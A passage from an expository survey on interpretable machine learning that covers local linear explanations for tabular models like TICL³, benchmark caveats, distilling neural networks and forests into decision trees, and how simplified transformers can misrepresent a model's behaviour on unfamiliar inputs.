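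The features have no names at this stage. To name each one, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training rows that activate it most strongly and search for a short rule that describes them. In census data on income, the rule for one feature was "not married, aged 34 or under, and below level 12 in education". But this rule describes only 56% of the rows that strongly activate the feature, and it misses something that the other 44% have in common.

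On seven datasets, XNNTab's F1 was at most 0.01 below the plain network's, so the readable last step barely reduced performance. XGBoost matched XNNTab on two datasets and beat it on five, with the widest lead on forest cover types, at 0.942 against 0.878. The model can also be hard to read. On forest cover types, an average of 115 features were active for each prediction, so a reader would need to go through 115 rules, and the search doesn't find a rule for every feature. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are added afterwards and are not always complete. Readers still depend on a second model, the rule learner, to interpret the network's features.

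### TICL³: a linear model for each query

In October 2026, Eisenberg and colleagues instead avoided unnamed features by predicting with a linear model of the original columns, such as debt ratio and late payments. Their method, TICL³, combines both standard remedies by deriving the linear model from an opaque one, as in model simplification, and then using the linear model itself to make the prediction, as in interpretable design.

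The foundation model, TabICLv2, first produces targets for the linear model to copy. Eisenberg and colleagues divide the training rows into five parts. For each part, they give TabICLv2 the other four parts with their outcomes and record its predictions for the rows left out. This prevents a borrower's outcome from influencing the prediction for that borrower. They also record the network's internal representation of each row, a long list of numbers that places similar cases near one another.

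TICL³ then fits one linear model to all of these predictions. This shared model is not very accurate on its own, because a single linear rule for everybody cannot follow the foundation model closely. For each new applicant, TICL³ therefore finds the 400 training rows whose representations are most similar to the applicant's and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows, giving more weight to more similar rows. Similarity has a maximum of 1, and a row that scores 0.9 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that scores 0.8.

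Adding the two sets of coefficients gives a single rule for this one applicant. Suppose the shared model for the bank is

$$0.10 + 0.20 \times \text{debt ratio} + 0.08 \times \text{late payments}$$

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments gets a score of 0.34. Suppose also that the shared model underestimates the risk of similar borrowers, and that the local correction is

$$-0.02 + 0.30 \times \text{debt ratio} + 0.05 \times \text{late payments}$$

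The combined rule is then

$$0.08 + 0.50 \times \text{debt ratio} + 0.13 \times \text{late payments} = 0.54$$

and the bank refuses the loan. If the average borrower has a debt ratio of 0.3 and one late payment, the rule gives that borrower 0.36. The applicant's higher debt ratio adds 0.05 and the extra late payment adds 0.13, which accounts exactly for the score of 0.54. In the real method, a last step forces the scores for "default" and "repay" to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1, so the contributions explain the score and not always the final probability.

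Over the 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost in 266 of them, and its average was higher than the EBM's on all four collections. It recovers about two thirds of the accuracy that a user loses by choosing an EBM over TabICLv2.

### What the coefficients leave out

The coefficients show the rule TICL³ applies to an applicant's features, but not where that rule came from. A neural network that nobody can follow selected the 400 similar borrowers and produced the predictions that both linear models copy. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still affect the outcome by changing which rows the method retrieves. A bank could thus show a rejected woman a rule that gives sex no weight, even though a man with the same finances would have received a different rule.

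For the same reason, an applicant can't reliably use the coefficients to decide what to change. Under the rule above, one fewer late payment would lower the score from 0.54 to 0.41. But that change would also alter the borrower's representation, neighbours and coefficients, so the new score could be higher or lower than 0.41. With an EBM, the bank can read the effect of the change from the model's curves and pair terms, because these are the same for every applicant.

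In one of the paper's experiments, on ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the local correction raised accuracy to 89.9%. The local correction without the shared model reached 90.2%, but for about a third of the cases all of its coefficients were zero, so it offered no explanation. The shared model therefore mainly gives every applicant some reasons, while the accuracy depends on the choice of neighbours, which readers can't see.

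The number of neighbours involves a small trade-off. Using 30 neighbours instead of 400 raised accuracy on the ten datasets by 1.3 points, but the explanations did worse on a test of whether the predicted probability falls steadily as features are removed in order of their stated importance. Four hundred neighbours is a quarter of the largest training set in these experiments, so the "local" model can describe a broad group of people.

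Eisenberg and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which they knew which features determined each answer. From each method they took as many features as actually mattered and scored the overlap with the correct ones from 0 to 1. TICL³ averaged 0.54, ahead of the EBM at about 0.46. LIME, which explains an opaque model by fitting a simple surrogate around each case, averaged about 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that TICL³ uses its coefficients to make predictions, while LIME's scores play no part in any prediction. This helps someone who wants to check how the model computed a score, but LIME was better at identifying the features that drive the outcome in this test.

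### Datasets, metrics and tuning

Averages over many datasets depend heavily on which ones the researchers include. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images, datasets with no real prediction task, and others with flaws such as leaked answers. They also found that different benchmarks used the same name for versions of a dataset that had different features or even different outcomes to predict.

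This affects the results for TICL³ and its competitors. TALENT supplies 181 of the 386 evaluations, and the EBM did worst there relative to the other models. Only 39 of TALENT's 300 datasets met Erickson and colleagues' criteria. Without TALENT, the EBM's average deficit falls from 3.5 points to 2.0 against TabICLv2 and from 1.1 points to 0.3 against CatBoost. We can't tell from the averages whether TALENT contains harder problems that expose a true weakness of additive models or whether many of its datasets are unrepresentative.

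Erickson and colleagues also excluded datasets where a random split between training and test data would be inappropriate, such as those where the model must predict next year from this year. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how models would perform for a lender whose applicants change with the economy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested its models on shifted data, for instance by leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training. The top three regression methods remained the best, while single trees and the linear model with added products and powers did worse relative to the other methods.

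Comparisons between models also depend on the metric. Zschech and colleagues tested eleven models on the stroke data, and seven had the same F1 of 0.928. If this F1 averages over both classes in proportion to their size, a model that never predicted a stroke would probably score about the same, because strokes are rare. The tie would then be no evidence that a readable model predicts strokes as well as an opaque one, since perhaps neither predicts any. The share of strokes that each model identifies would be more useful to a hospital.

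Differences in tuning can reverse a ranking. IGANN's developers reported that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found the EBM generally stronger. It attributes the difference to the developers' EBM settings, which allowed no feature pairs and so left only single-feature curves. Default settings can also mislead. A neural additive model came last on most of Zschech and colleagues' datasets because it overfitted badly with its recommended settings, and they suggested that it needed more careful tuning. Rudin's complaint that researchers tune competing methods too little therefore applies to comparisons among interpretable models too.

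A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of mistakes when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 96% to 97% removes a quarter of all mistakes, while raising it from 66% to 67% removes about 3%. On a test set of 400 cases, the largest that Eisenberg and colleagues used, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a one-point lead on one dataset is almost no evidence that a model is better. An average lead of one point over hundreds of datasets is meaningful, but a bank choosing a model has only its own dataset to judge by.

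If the bank lost the full 3.5 points of accuracy by choosing an EBM over a foundation model, it would make 350 more mistakes a year on 10,000 applicants. Those mistakes would cost $1.75 million if they were all loans to people who default, at a loss of $5,000 each, but $105,000 if they were all refusals of good borrowers, each worth $300 in profit. Both kinds of mistake lower accuracy equally, so the bank has to work out the cost from its own loans.

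## Turning a neural network into a decision tree

A bank can simplify an accurate neural network by deriving a decision tree from it. This is easier in one respect than growing a tree from scratch, because the bank's records cover only people who borrowed, while the network can make a prediction for any hypothetical borrower.

### TREPAN and invented examples

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that builds a decision tree to copy a neural network's predictions. An ordinary tree has few examples left for choosing its lower splits, so TREPAN generates more. Suppose only 12 past borrowers reach the branch for people with more than one late payment and a debt ratio above 0.35. TREPAN generates additional borrowers who meet both conditions, choosing each feature's value at random so that values appear roughly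 as often as they do in the records, and labels these borrowers with the network's predictions. It uses at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, to choose each split. It also relabels the real training examples with the network's predictions, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes.

TREPAN next splits the node where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each node by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A node that 20% of borrowers reach, with 30% disagreement, scores 0.06, so it is split before one that 5% reach, with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. A split can also combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three: more than one late payment, a debt ratio above 0.35, no savings". In the experiments, growth stopped at 15 splits.

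The table compares the results with those of C4.5, a standard tree algorithm. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between the C4.5 tree and the network was closed by the TREPAN tree.

| Task | Network | C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree | Fidelity to network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 80% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 52% |
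| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 29% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 53% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, though the difference was not significant for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. They also had fewer splits, about 10 compared with 155 on the protein-coding data. But each split could contain several conditions, and on the other three tasks the TREPAN trees had more conditions in total, though sometimes only slightly more.

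On the promoter data, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. A sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so whenever the two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences, and the network was three points more accurate overall. The network must therefore have been the correct one on about 8.7% of all sequences and the tree on about 5.7%, where failing to copy the network made the tree more accurate.

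TREPAN draws each feature separately when it invents examples, so it can produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. It may then waste splits on copying the network's predictions for people who can't exist.

### Learning from probabilities

TREPAN copied only the class that the network predicted. Most later methods also copy the probabilities behind the prediction, an approach that *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made popular. In the paper's example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These probabilities contain information that the label "BMW" lacks, because they show which wrong classes are more similar to the correct one.

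Distillation in this form has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on labelled examples.
2. Run the teacher on a set of inputs, which need not have labels, and record its probability for every class. These are the soft targets.
3. Train the student to match the soft targets, usually with a smaller weight on the true labels where they exist.
4. Use the student on its own.

The second step needs an adjustment, because a confident teacher's small probabilities are too close to zero to affect the student's training. The teacher computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with

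$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.0045%. At $T=5$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can hardly miss that the car looks more like a truck than like a carrot. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to $T=1$ for use.

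Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. The teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they raised one number, the student's general bias towards answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They used the test set to choose the size of this increase, which biases the figure upward. Even so, nearly all of the student's ability to recognize 3s must have come from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

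A bank predicting default has only two classes, so there are no near misses of this kind to learn from. The teacher's probabilities still help by removing noise. If ten borrowers in a leaf each have a 30% risk, anywhere from one to five of them may easily default, and a tree trained on the labels would estimate the risk at anywhere from 10% to 50%. A good teacher gives each borrower a probability near 30%, so the leaf's average is also near 30%. If the teacher is wrong about them, the student inherits the error. The gain also disappears when the teacher is overconfident, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out, because soft targets of 0.999 and 0.001 are nearly the same as labels.

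Both networks in the MNIST experiment were opaque, and Hinton and colleagues wanted to save computing rather than explain the teacher. But the student can be a different kind of model. For instance, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, but builds it from logical operations.

### The soft decision tree

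Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, chose a tree as the student. An ordinary tree sends each case left or right, and no small change to a split makes its error fall smoothly. Theirs sends an image both ways with different probabilities, so that training can adjust every node at once by small steps. Node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight for each pixel, and a bias $b_i$. The probability of going right is

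$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that logistic regression uses to squeeze a score into a probability. Each node is thus a small logistic regression over the whole image. If an image goes right with probability 0.9 at the first node and 0.8 at the second, it reaches the leaf beyond them with probability 0.72. Every leaf holds one fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, whatever image arrives.

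Training compares each leaf's probabilities with the target and weights the mismatch by the chance of reaching that leaf:

$$L(x) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x)\left(-\sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k\right)$$

Here $P^\ell(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, $Q^\ell_k$ is the leaf's probability for digit $k$, and $T_k$ is the target probability, which mixes the true label with the teacher's prediction. (The formula above follows the paper's description of the loss, because the formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number and must contain an error.) The loss falls when the filters send an image towards leaves that better predict its targets, or when a leaf's probabilities move closer to the targets of the images it receives.

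Training got stuck when nodes sent almost every input to one side, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty with each level down the tree, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom. For the final prediction, they used only the most probable leaf. Averaging over all leaves was very slightly more accurate, but every filter in the tree would then have contributed to every prediction.

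Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, tried the same with ordinary trees, in which each question is about a single feature. Their tree learned to predict the teacher's raw scores for all classes, and its answer was the class with the highest score. The table compares the two experiments. The Letter dataset contains measurements of printed capital letters, and the task in Connect-4 is to predict who will win a board game from a given position.

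| Student | Dataset | Teacher | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, depth 8 | MNIST | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | 49% |
| Soft tree, depth 9 | Letter | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 17% |
| Ordinary tree, depth 10 | MNIST | 99.25% | 84.50% | 86.55% | 14% |
| Ordinary tree, depth 10 | Connect-4 | 86.62% | 70.44% | 73.42% | 18% |

Distillation helped every time, but the best result still left half of the gap, and the others left more than four fifths. Even the distilled soft tree made 324 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, about four times its teacher's 79. The theory of approximation and estimation error suggests that a teacher reduces estimation error by supplying better targets, and possibly more of them. It doesn't reduce approximation error, which is the error of the best tree of that depth. Where most of the gap remains, the tree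 is probably too small for the task, or the training failed to find a good one.

The Letter results give some support to the second explanation. Breiman's single CART tree reached 87.6% accuracy on what appears to be the same dataset, higher than the distilled soft tree, although his tree was probably much deeper.

### Reading a node that weighs every pixel

Frosst and Hinton used a tree so that anyone could follow a decision by looking at the filters on the path to the leaf. But on MNIST, a path of depth 8 has eight filters of 784 weights each, so one prediction depends on 6,272 weights. Nobody could work through that many by hand, so the tree is not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

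Readers can view a filter as a picture, though, and some of the pictures make sense. In a tree of depth 4, one of the lowest nodes had only to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect-4 tree, the first filter separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, which Frosst and Hinton took as a discovery about the game. Nodes near the top of the digit tree must split all ten digits into two groups, and a filter that does so need not match any stroke a person could name. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, and the paper shows pictures only for smaller trees.

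Each node in the ordinary trees is a simple test, such as whether a pixel is darker than a certain grey, but the result means nothing to a reader, and ten such results in a row don't describe a digit. The ordinary trees are also ten points less accurate than the soft tree. The bank's table has meaningful columns, so either kind of node would be easier to read there, and a filter over five features would be no harder to read than a small scorecard.

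### Replacing the network or explaining it

On the heart disease data, a hospital that replaced the network with TREPAN's tree would get a true explanation of every diagnosis, but accuracy would drop from 84.5% to 81.8%. Keeping the network and using the tree as a surrogate to explain it would keep accuracy at 84.5%, but the explanation would be false for the 5.9% of patients on whom the two models disagree.

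Rudin argues that the second use can't be made safe. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the network completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the network any more. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin concludes that a user who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust either the explanations or the network.

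The best reply is that the hospital can tell, at least in part, whether the tree's explanation is true. It can run both the network and the tree on every patient. When they disagree, it knows that the tree's explanation is false and can withhold it or call in a doctor. When they agree, staff can test the explanation by changing a value on the tree's path, such as the patient's blood pressure, and running the network again to see whether its prediction changes as the tree's does.

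This reply addresses the arithmetic but not Rudin's other worry, that two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as in her objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Testing a few altered inputs will expose only some of these cases. The hospital also has two models to maintain and check. It might accept that for 2.7 points of accuracy, but on the voting data, where the gap was 1.4 points, the tree alone looks like the better choice.

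### Converting a forest exactly

Perfect fidelity is possible for some opaque models. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. For example, a forest might have three trees that each test one condition: whether the borrower has more than one late payment, whether the debt ratio is above 0.35, and whether the borrower has no savings. The forest predicts default if at least two conditions are true. A single tree can make the same predictions by checking the first two conditions, then checking the third only if exactly one of them is true. This tree has six leaves and a depth of three.

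For larger forests, the method collects every threshold that any of the trees uses. These cut the space of possible borrowers into boxes, and the forest's vote is the same everywhere inside a box. The algorithm then looks for the shallowest tree that separates boxes with different votes. It works recursively, since the best tree for a region consists of a split and the best trees for the two parts. If $\Phi$ is the depth needed, then

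$$\Phi(\text{region}) = \min_{\text{splits}}\left[1 + \max(\Phi(\text{left}), \Phi(\text{right}))\right]$$

and $\Phi$ is zero for a region where all boxes have the same vote. The number of boxes grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion. The problem is NP-hard, as is merely checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere. With shortcuts that skip most of the regions, Vidal and colleagues still found the smallest tree for many practical datasets.

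In the worst case, the single tree is as deep as all the forest's trees combined, as in the example with three questions. Vidal and colleagues report that real forests usually need much less depth. But *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that these single trees contain many regions that don't help classify actual samples. The regions are there because an exact copy has to reproduce the forest's vote for every possible borrower, including those who will never apply.

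These trees contradict Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong", but they fit the reasoning behind it, because once the bank has an exact tree, it can delete the forest and lose nothing. Whether it gains anything depends on the size of the tree. Vidal and colleagues consider exact conversion of neural networks infeasible in most cases because the networks' decision boundaries are too irregular.

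### Distilled trees that change from run to run

Someone who uses a tree to learn about a network will want to get the same tree each time they build it. But the invented examples are random, so a new set may change which of two closely matched splits is chosen near the top, and everything below then changes. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how many invented examples it takes to prevent this. At each split, their algorithm estimates the chance that a new set of examples would lead to a different choice. If the chance is too high, it generates more examples and tries again, up to a set limit.

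They first fitted a random forest to 1,000 artificial cases with five features, then distilled that forest 100 times into trees of five levels. With a cap of 10,000 examples per split, the 100 runs produced many different trees. They all agreed only when the cap was raised to a million. Raising the cap hardly changed the trees' fidelity to the forest, which averaged about 95%, so the instability of the explanations was not visible in the fidelity scores.

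The researchers then used records of 836 patients who had answered an 88-question survey and received a clinical diagnosis for severe depression. With up to 500,000 invented patients per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. That tree uses at most five questions per patient, and its predictions match the forest's 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters less if the tree replaces its teacher. A clinic that screens patients with the five questions can truthfully say how it reached each result, even if chance helped to choose the questions. But if the clinic wants to know what the forest relies on, it needs a tree that comes out the same each time. The 86 runs also all distilled the same forest. The study did not test whether another 836 patients would have led to a different forest and tree, so the 86% figure probably overstates how reproducible the whole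 procedure is.

### Trees that play games and steer robots

A slightly imperfect copy of a game-playing network can do far worse than its fidelity suggests, because each move affects the positions that follow. If a tree copies 99.9% of the network's moves in a 1,000-move game, it will make about one mistake, perhaps early on, and then face positions that the network never reached and the tree never trained on. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound under which the loss over $T$ moves can grow with $T^2\varepsilon$, instead of $T\varepsilon$, if the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per move.

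*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) deals with this using an algorithm called VIPER. It lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in every position the tree reached, adds these examples to the training data, and grows a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. VIPER also uses the network's estimate of how good each move is to give more weight to positions where the worst move would do a lot of harm, so the tree uses its splits there. In the video game Pong, for example, almost any move will do while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as it arrives loses the point.

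The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks, with perfect scores on Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. The Pong trees received the positions and speeds of the objects as input, not the pixels. Few people could make sense of a tree with several hundred nodes, but a computer can check one far more easily than it can check a network. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove by computer that their tree never loses a simplified version of Pong. They instead found a starting position from which it loses, despite its perfect test score. After making the paddle slightly longer, they were able to complete the proof.

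*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller trees can play as well as VIPER's. Li and colleagues object to using VIPER's trees as surrogates, because some positions in the training data come up only when the tree makes a mistake, yet they shape its structure. This is appropriate for a tree that will play on its own, but it distorts a tree meant to explain the network.

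*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, October 2026) replaces a language model, GPT-6 Luna, with a decision tree in a simulated warehouse. A robot follows a planned route and sometimes freezes in front of an unexpected obstacle. A supervisor must then decide whether to plan a new route, wait, or call a human. GPT-6 Luna can make this decision but takes about a second and a half each time. Ceder and colleagues store its answers as rules in the tree, which answers by itself once the model has given the same answer in more than one episode. After each episode, they rerun the simulation without each intervention to see whether it was necessary, and they retire rules that rarely help.

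They tested the supervisors on 20 new layouts in which the robot would otherwise fail. On average over three runs, the language model handled 16.3 correctly, and the finished tree handled 18.3 without consulting the model. Rules written by experts for these situations handled 18. The paper's data suggest two reasons why the tree did better than the model it learned from. The tree's answers arrived at once, while the model's took effect about eight control steps late. The reruns also gave the tree information that the model had lacked. For example, the model's first rule for pedestrians was to wait, which always seemed to work because pedestrians walk on. The reruns showed that waiting was usually unnecessary, and the rule was gone after six episodes. On 100 further layouts, trees grown with the reruns handled about 95, compared with 92 or 93 for trees grown without them.

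This problem is small, with six possible responses and a final tree of about 30 rules, and it probably suits trees unusually well. The experts' rules show that a good short solution existed.

### When a tree of fixed depth is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) give a general mathematical answer to whether a short solution exists. They take a yes-or-no rule, such as a network's decisions, and a family of simple tests that a tree may use at its nodes. They ask how deep the tree must be to copy the rule to any desired accuracy, whatever the data look like. There are exactly three possibilities, which they illustrate with a ball. In two dimensions, the rule is whether a point lies within distance 1 of the centre.

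If the tests can use only a point's height, no tree can reproduce the rule. The centre and a point far to its right have the same height, so every tree gives them the same label, but the rule labels them differently. If half of the data lie at each of these points, every tree misclassifies half of the data.

If the tests can use any straight line, a deep enough tree can copy the rule as closely as needed, but no single depth is enough for every dataset. The more tightly the points cluster around the edge of the disc, the more lines a tree needs to follow the curve.

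If there is also a gap around the disc where no data fall, a fixed depth is enough. Suppose no point lies between distance 1 and 1.1 from the center. An octagon drawn around the disc has its corners at distance $1/\cos(22.5°)$, or about 1.08, so it fits inside the gap. A tree that checks the eight sides makes no mistakes, wherever the remaining points lie. With a gap of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides.

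Bressan and colleagues prove that, when the tests have a finite VC dimension, there are no intermediate cases in which the required depth increases as the user demands more accuracy. The proof starts from trees of some fixed depth that always do a little better than guessing. A fixed number of these trees, voting together, can get every case right. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on, merges them into a single tree whose depth is the sum of their depths, as it was for forests.

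A tree of fixed depth can still be too deep to read. Merging 25 trees of depth 3 in this way gives a tree of depth 75. The third case also includes the parity of ten yes-or-no answers, whose tree has 1,024 leaves. The choice of tests can matter more than the depth. With tests of the form "are at least $m$ of the ten answers yes?", a tree can find the number of yes answers by repeatedly halving the range of possible counts, which takes only 11 leaves and a depth of four. TREPAN's compound questions and the soft tree's filters also reduce the number of questions but make each one harder to read.

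### When the tree is easy to find

Bressan and colleagues do not address how long it takes to find the tree, and a small tree may exist that no fast algorithm can find. Koch and colleagues' hardness result covers algorithms that only query the network, as TREPAN does. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) showed that looking inside the network can make the problem much easier.

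The method requires the network to represent each step of the tree as a weighted sum of its units' activity. For example, if one path in the tree leads to borrowers with two late payments and no savings, some weighted sum must equal 1 for exactly these borrowers and 0 for everyone else. The algorithm starts with single conditions and tries to fit such a sum for each. It keeps the conditions for which this works, extends each with every possible further condition, and tests again. It then assembles the best tree from the combinations that pass. Boix-Adserà proves that the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, though for some kinds of data it doubles with each level of depth.

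To test this, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, trained a network to imitate each one, and tried to recover the tree from the network. The algorithm perfectly recovered all 15 trees of depth 2 to 4. At depth 5 it recovered four of five, and the fifth result agreed with the network on 97% of inputs. At that depth, the algorithm tested about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible combinations.

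Distillation can also need far less data than learning. When a perfect copy exists, the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ grows only with $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, regardless of the size of the teacher and student model classes. For an error of 1% with 99% confidence, that is about 460 examples, up to a constant factor. The examples can be unlabeled because the teacher labels them.

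All of these networks had learned a small tree because Boix-Adserà had trained them on one. Boix-Adserà accepts that networks also learn functions that no small tree computes. There may be no small tree for the algorithm to find in a network that reads handwriting.

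## Simplified transformers that fail on unfamiliar inputs

When a network is too complicated for a small tree to copy, researchers often simplify only part of it. They replace some of the network's internal numbers with simpler versions and study the result in place of the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a simplified network still matches the original out of distribution, meaning on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

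In Friedman and colleagues' main task, models had to predict closing brackets. After `({}{}`, the next closing bracket has to be `)`, because only the first bracket is still open. A model therefore has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back. The strings used 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and the researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

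### How a transformer matches brackets

The models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (here, each bracket) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, every position $j$ up to and including $i$ produces a key vector $k_j$, and the share of attention that $i$ gives to $j$ is

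$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

The shares add up to 1, and position $i$ receives a weighted average of information from the other positions, with these shares as weights.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings, using one attention head per layer and vectors of 32 numbers. The trained models resembled an algorithm that people had already written for the task. The first layer computes the current depth (the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones). The second layer gives most of its attention to the most recent opening bracket at that depth. For example, at the end of `({}{}` the depth is 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(`.

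The researchers tested the models on three kinds of new strings. Some had familiar structures with different bracket types, such as `{()}` after training on `({})`. Others had opening and closing patterns absent from training, and the rest nested brackets more than ten levels deep. The original models had perfect accuracy on familiar structures, nearly perfect accuracy on new ones and about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting.

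### Three ways to simplify attention

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the attention in the second layer. One method, dimensionality reduction, describes each key and query vector with fewer numbers. The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, calculated the directions in which the vectors varied most, and kept only each vector's position along the top few. Keeping four directions reduces each vector from 32 numbers to four.

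Clustering instead sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group, which leaves a short list of cases for a person to examine. One-position attention gives all the attention to the position with the highest share, so shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0. Unlike the other two methods, it doesn't depend on a data sample.

They measured fidelity in two ways. The first was how often the copy and the original made the same prediction, as with distilled trees. The second compared their attention patterns, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

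$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j P_j \log_2 \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j Q_j \log_2 \frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

This is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no position in common. It can reveal changes in attention that do not alter the prediction.

### Copies that do worse and copies that do better

On familiar structures, a simplified copy with only four directions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On new structures, the original was still nearly always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap. The strings with familiar structures were also unusually short, but the gap appeared on short strings with new structures too, so length alone can't explain it. Studying only the copy would therefore lead someone to underestimate how well the original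 handles new structures.

The simplified models often attended to a position that was wrong by an even number of places, which suggests that they retained whether a depth was odd or even but lost the exact depth. Whether a depth is odd or even is useful information because a bracket and its partner are always an odd number of positions apart, and it shows up strongly in the leading directions of the vectors. The exact depth is harder to recover from a few directions. In the test of deeper nesting, even a copy with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded.

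One-position attention erred the other way. It closely matched the original on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In some deeply nested strings, the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave other brackets enough to make its prediction wrong. One-position attention removes this interference. A researcher who relied on this copy would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

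The simplified copies may have done worse on new strings because dimensionality reduction and clustering discarded parts of the trained model that helped it handle unfamiliar inputs. Restricting a learner to simpler models reduces its estimation error, but that benefit doesn't apply here because the copies were made by simplifying a model after training, not by training a simpler one.

### Completing computer code

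Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, that predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time by reducing its key and query vectors, then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on characters the original predicted correctly. The two agreed consistently more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, languages the models had never seen.

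The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. When the researchers kept 16 of the 64 directions in one head, the simplified copy agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in these words in Java, and on as few as 61% in an unseen language. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. To copy a name, the head must attend to exactly the right place. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on the surrounding text.

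Some unfamiliar inputs caused no gap. The simplified copies were as faithful on more deeply nested Java functions as on ordinary ones, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. In a third task, the models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Using a verb in new combinations caused no visible gap, and sequences longer than those in training caused only a small one.

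### Why simplification favours easy features

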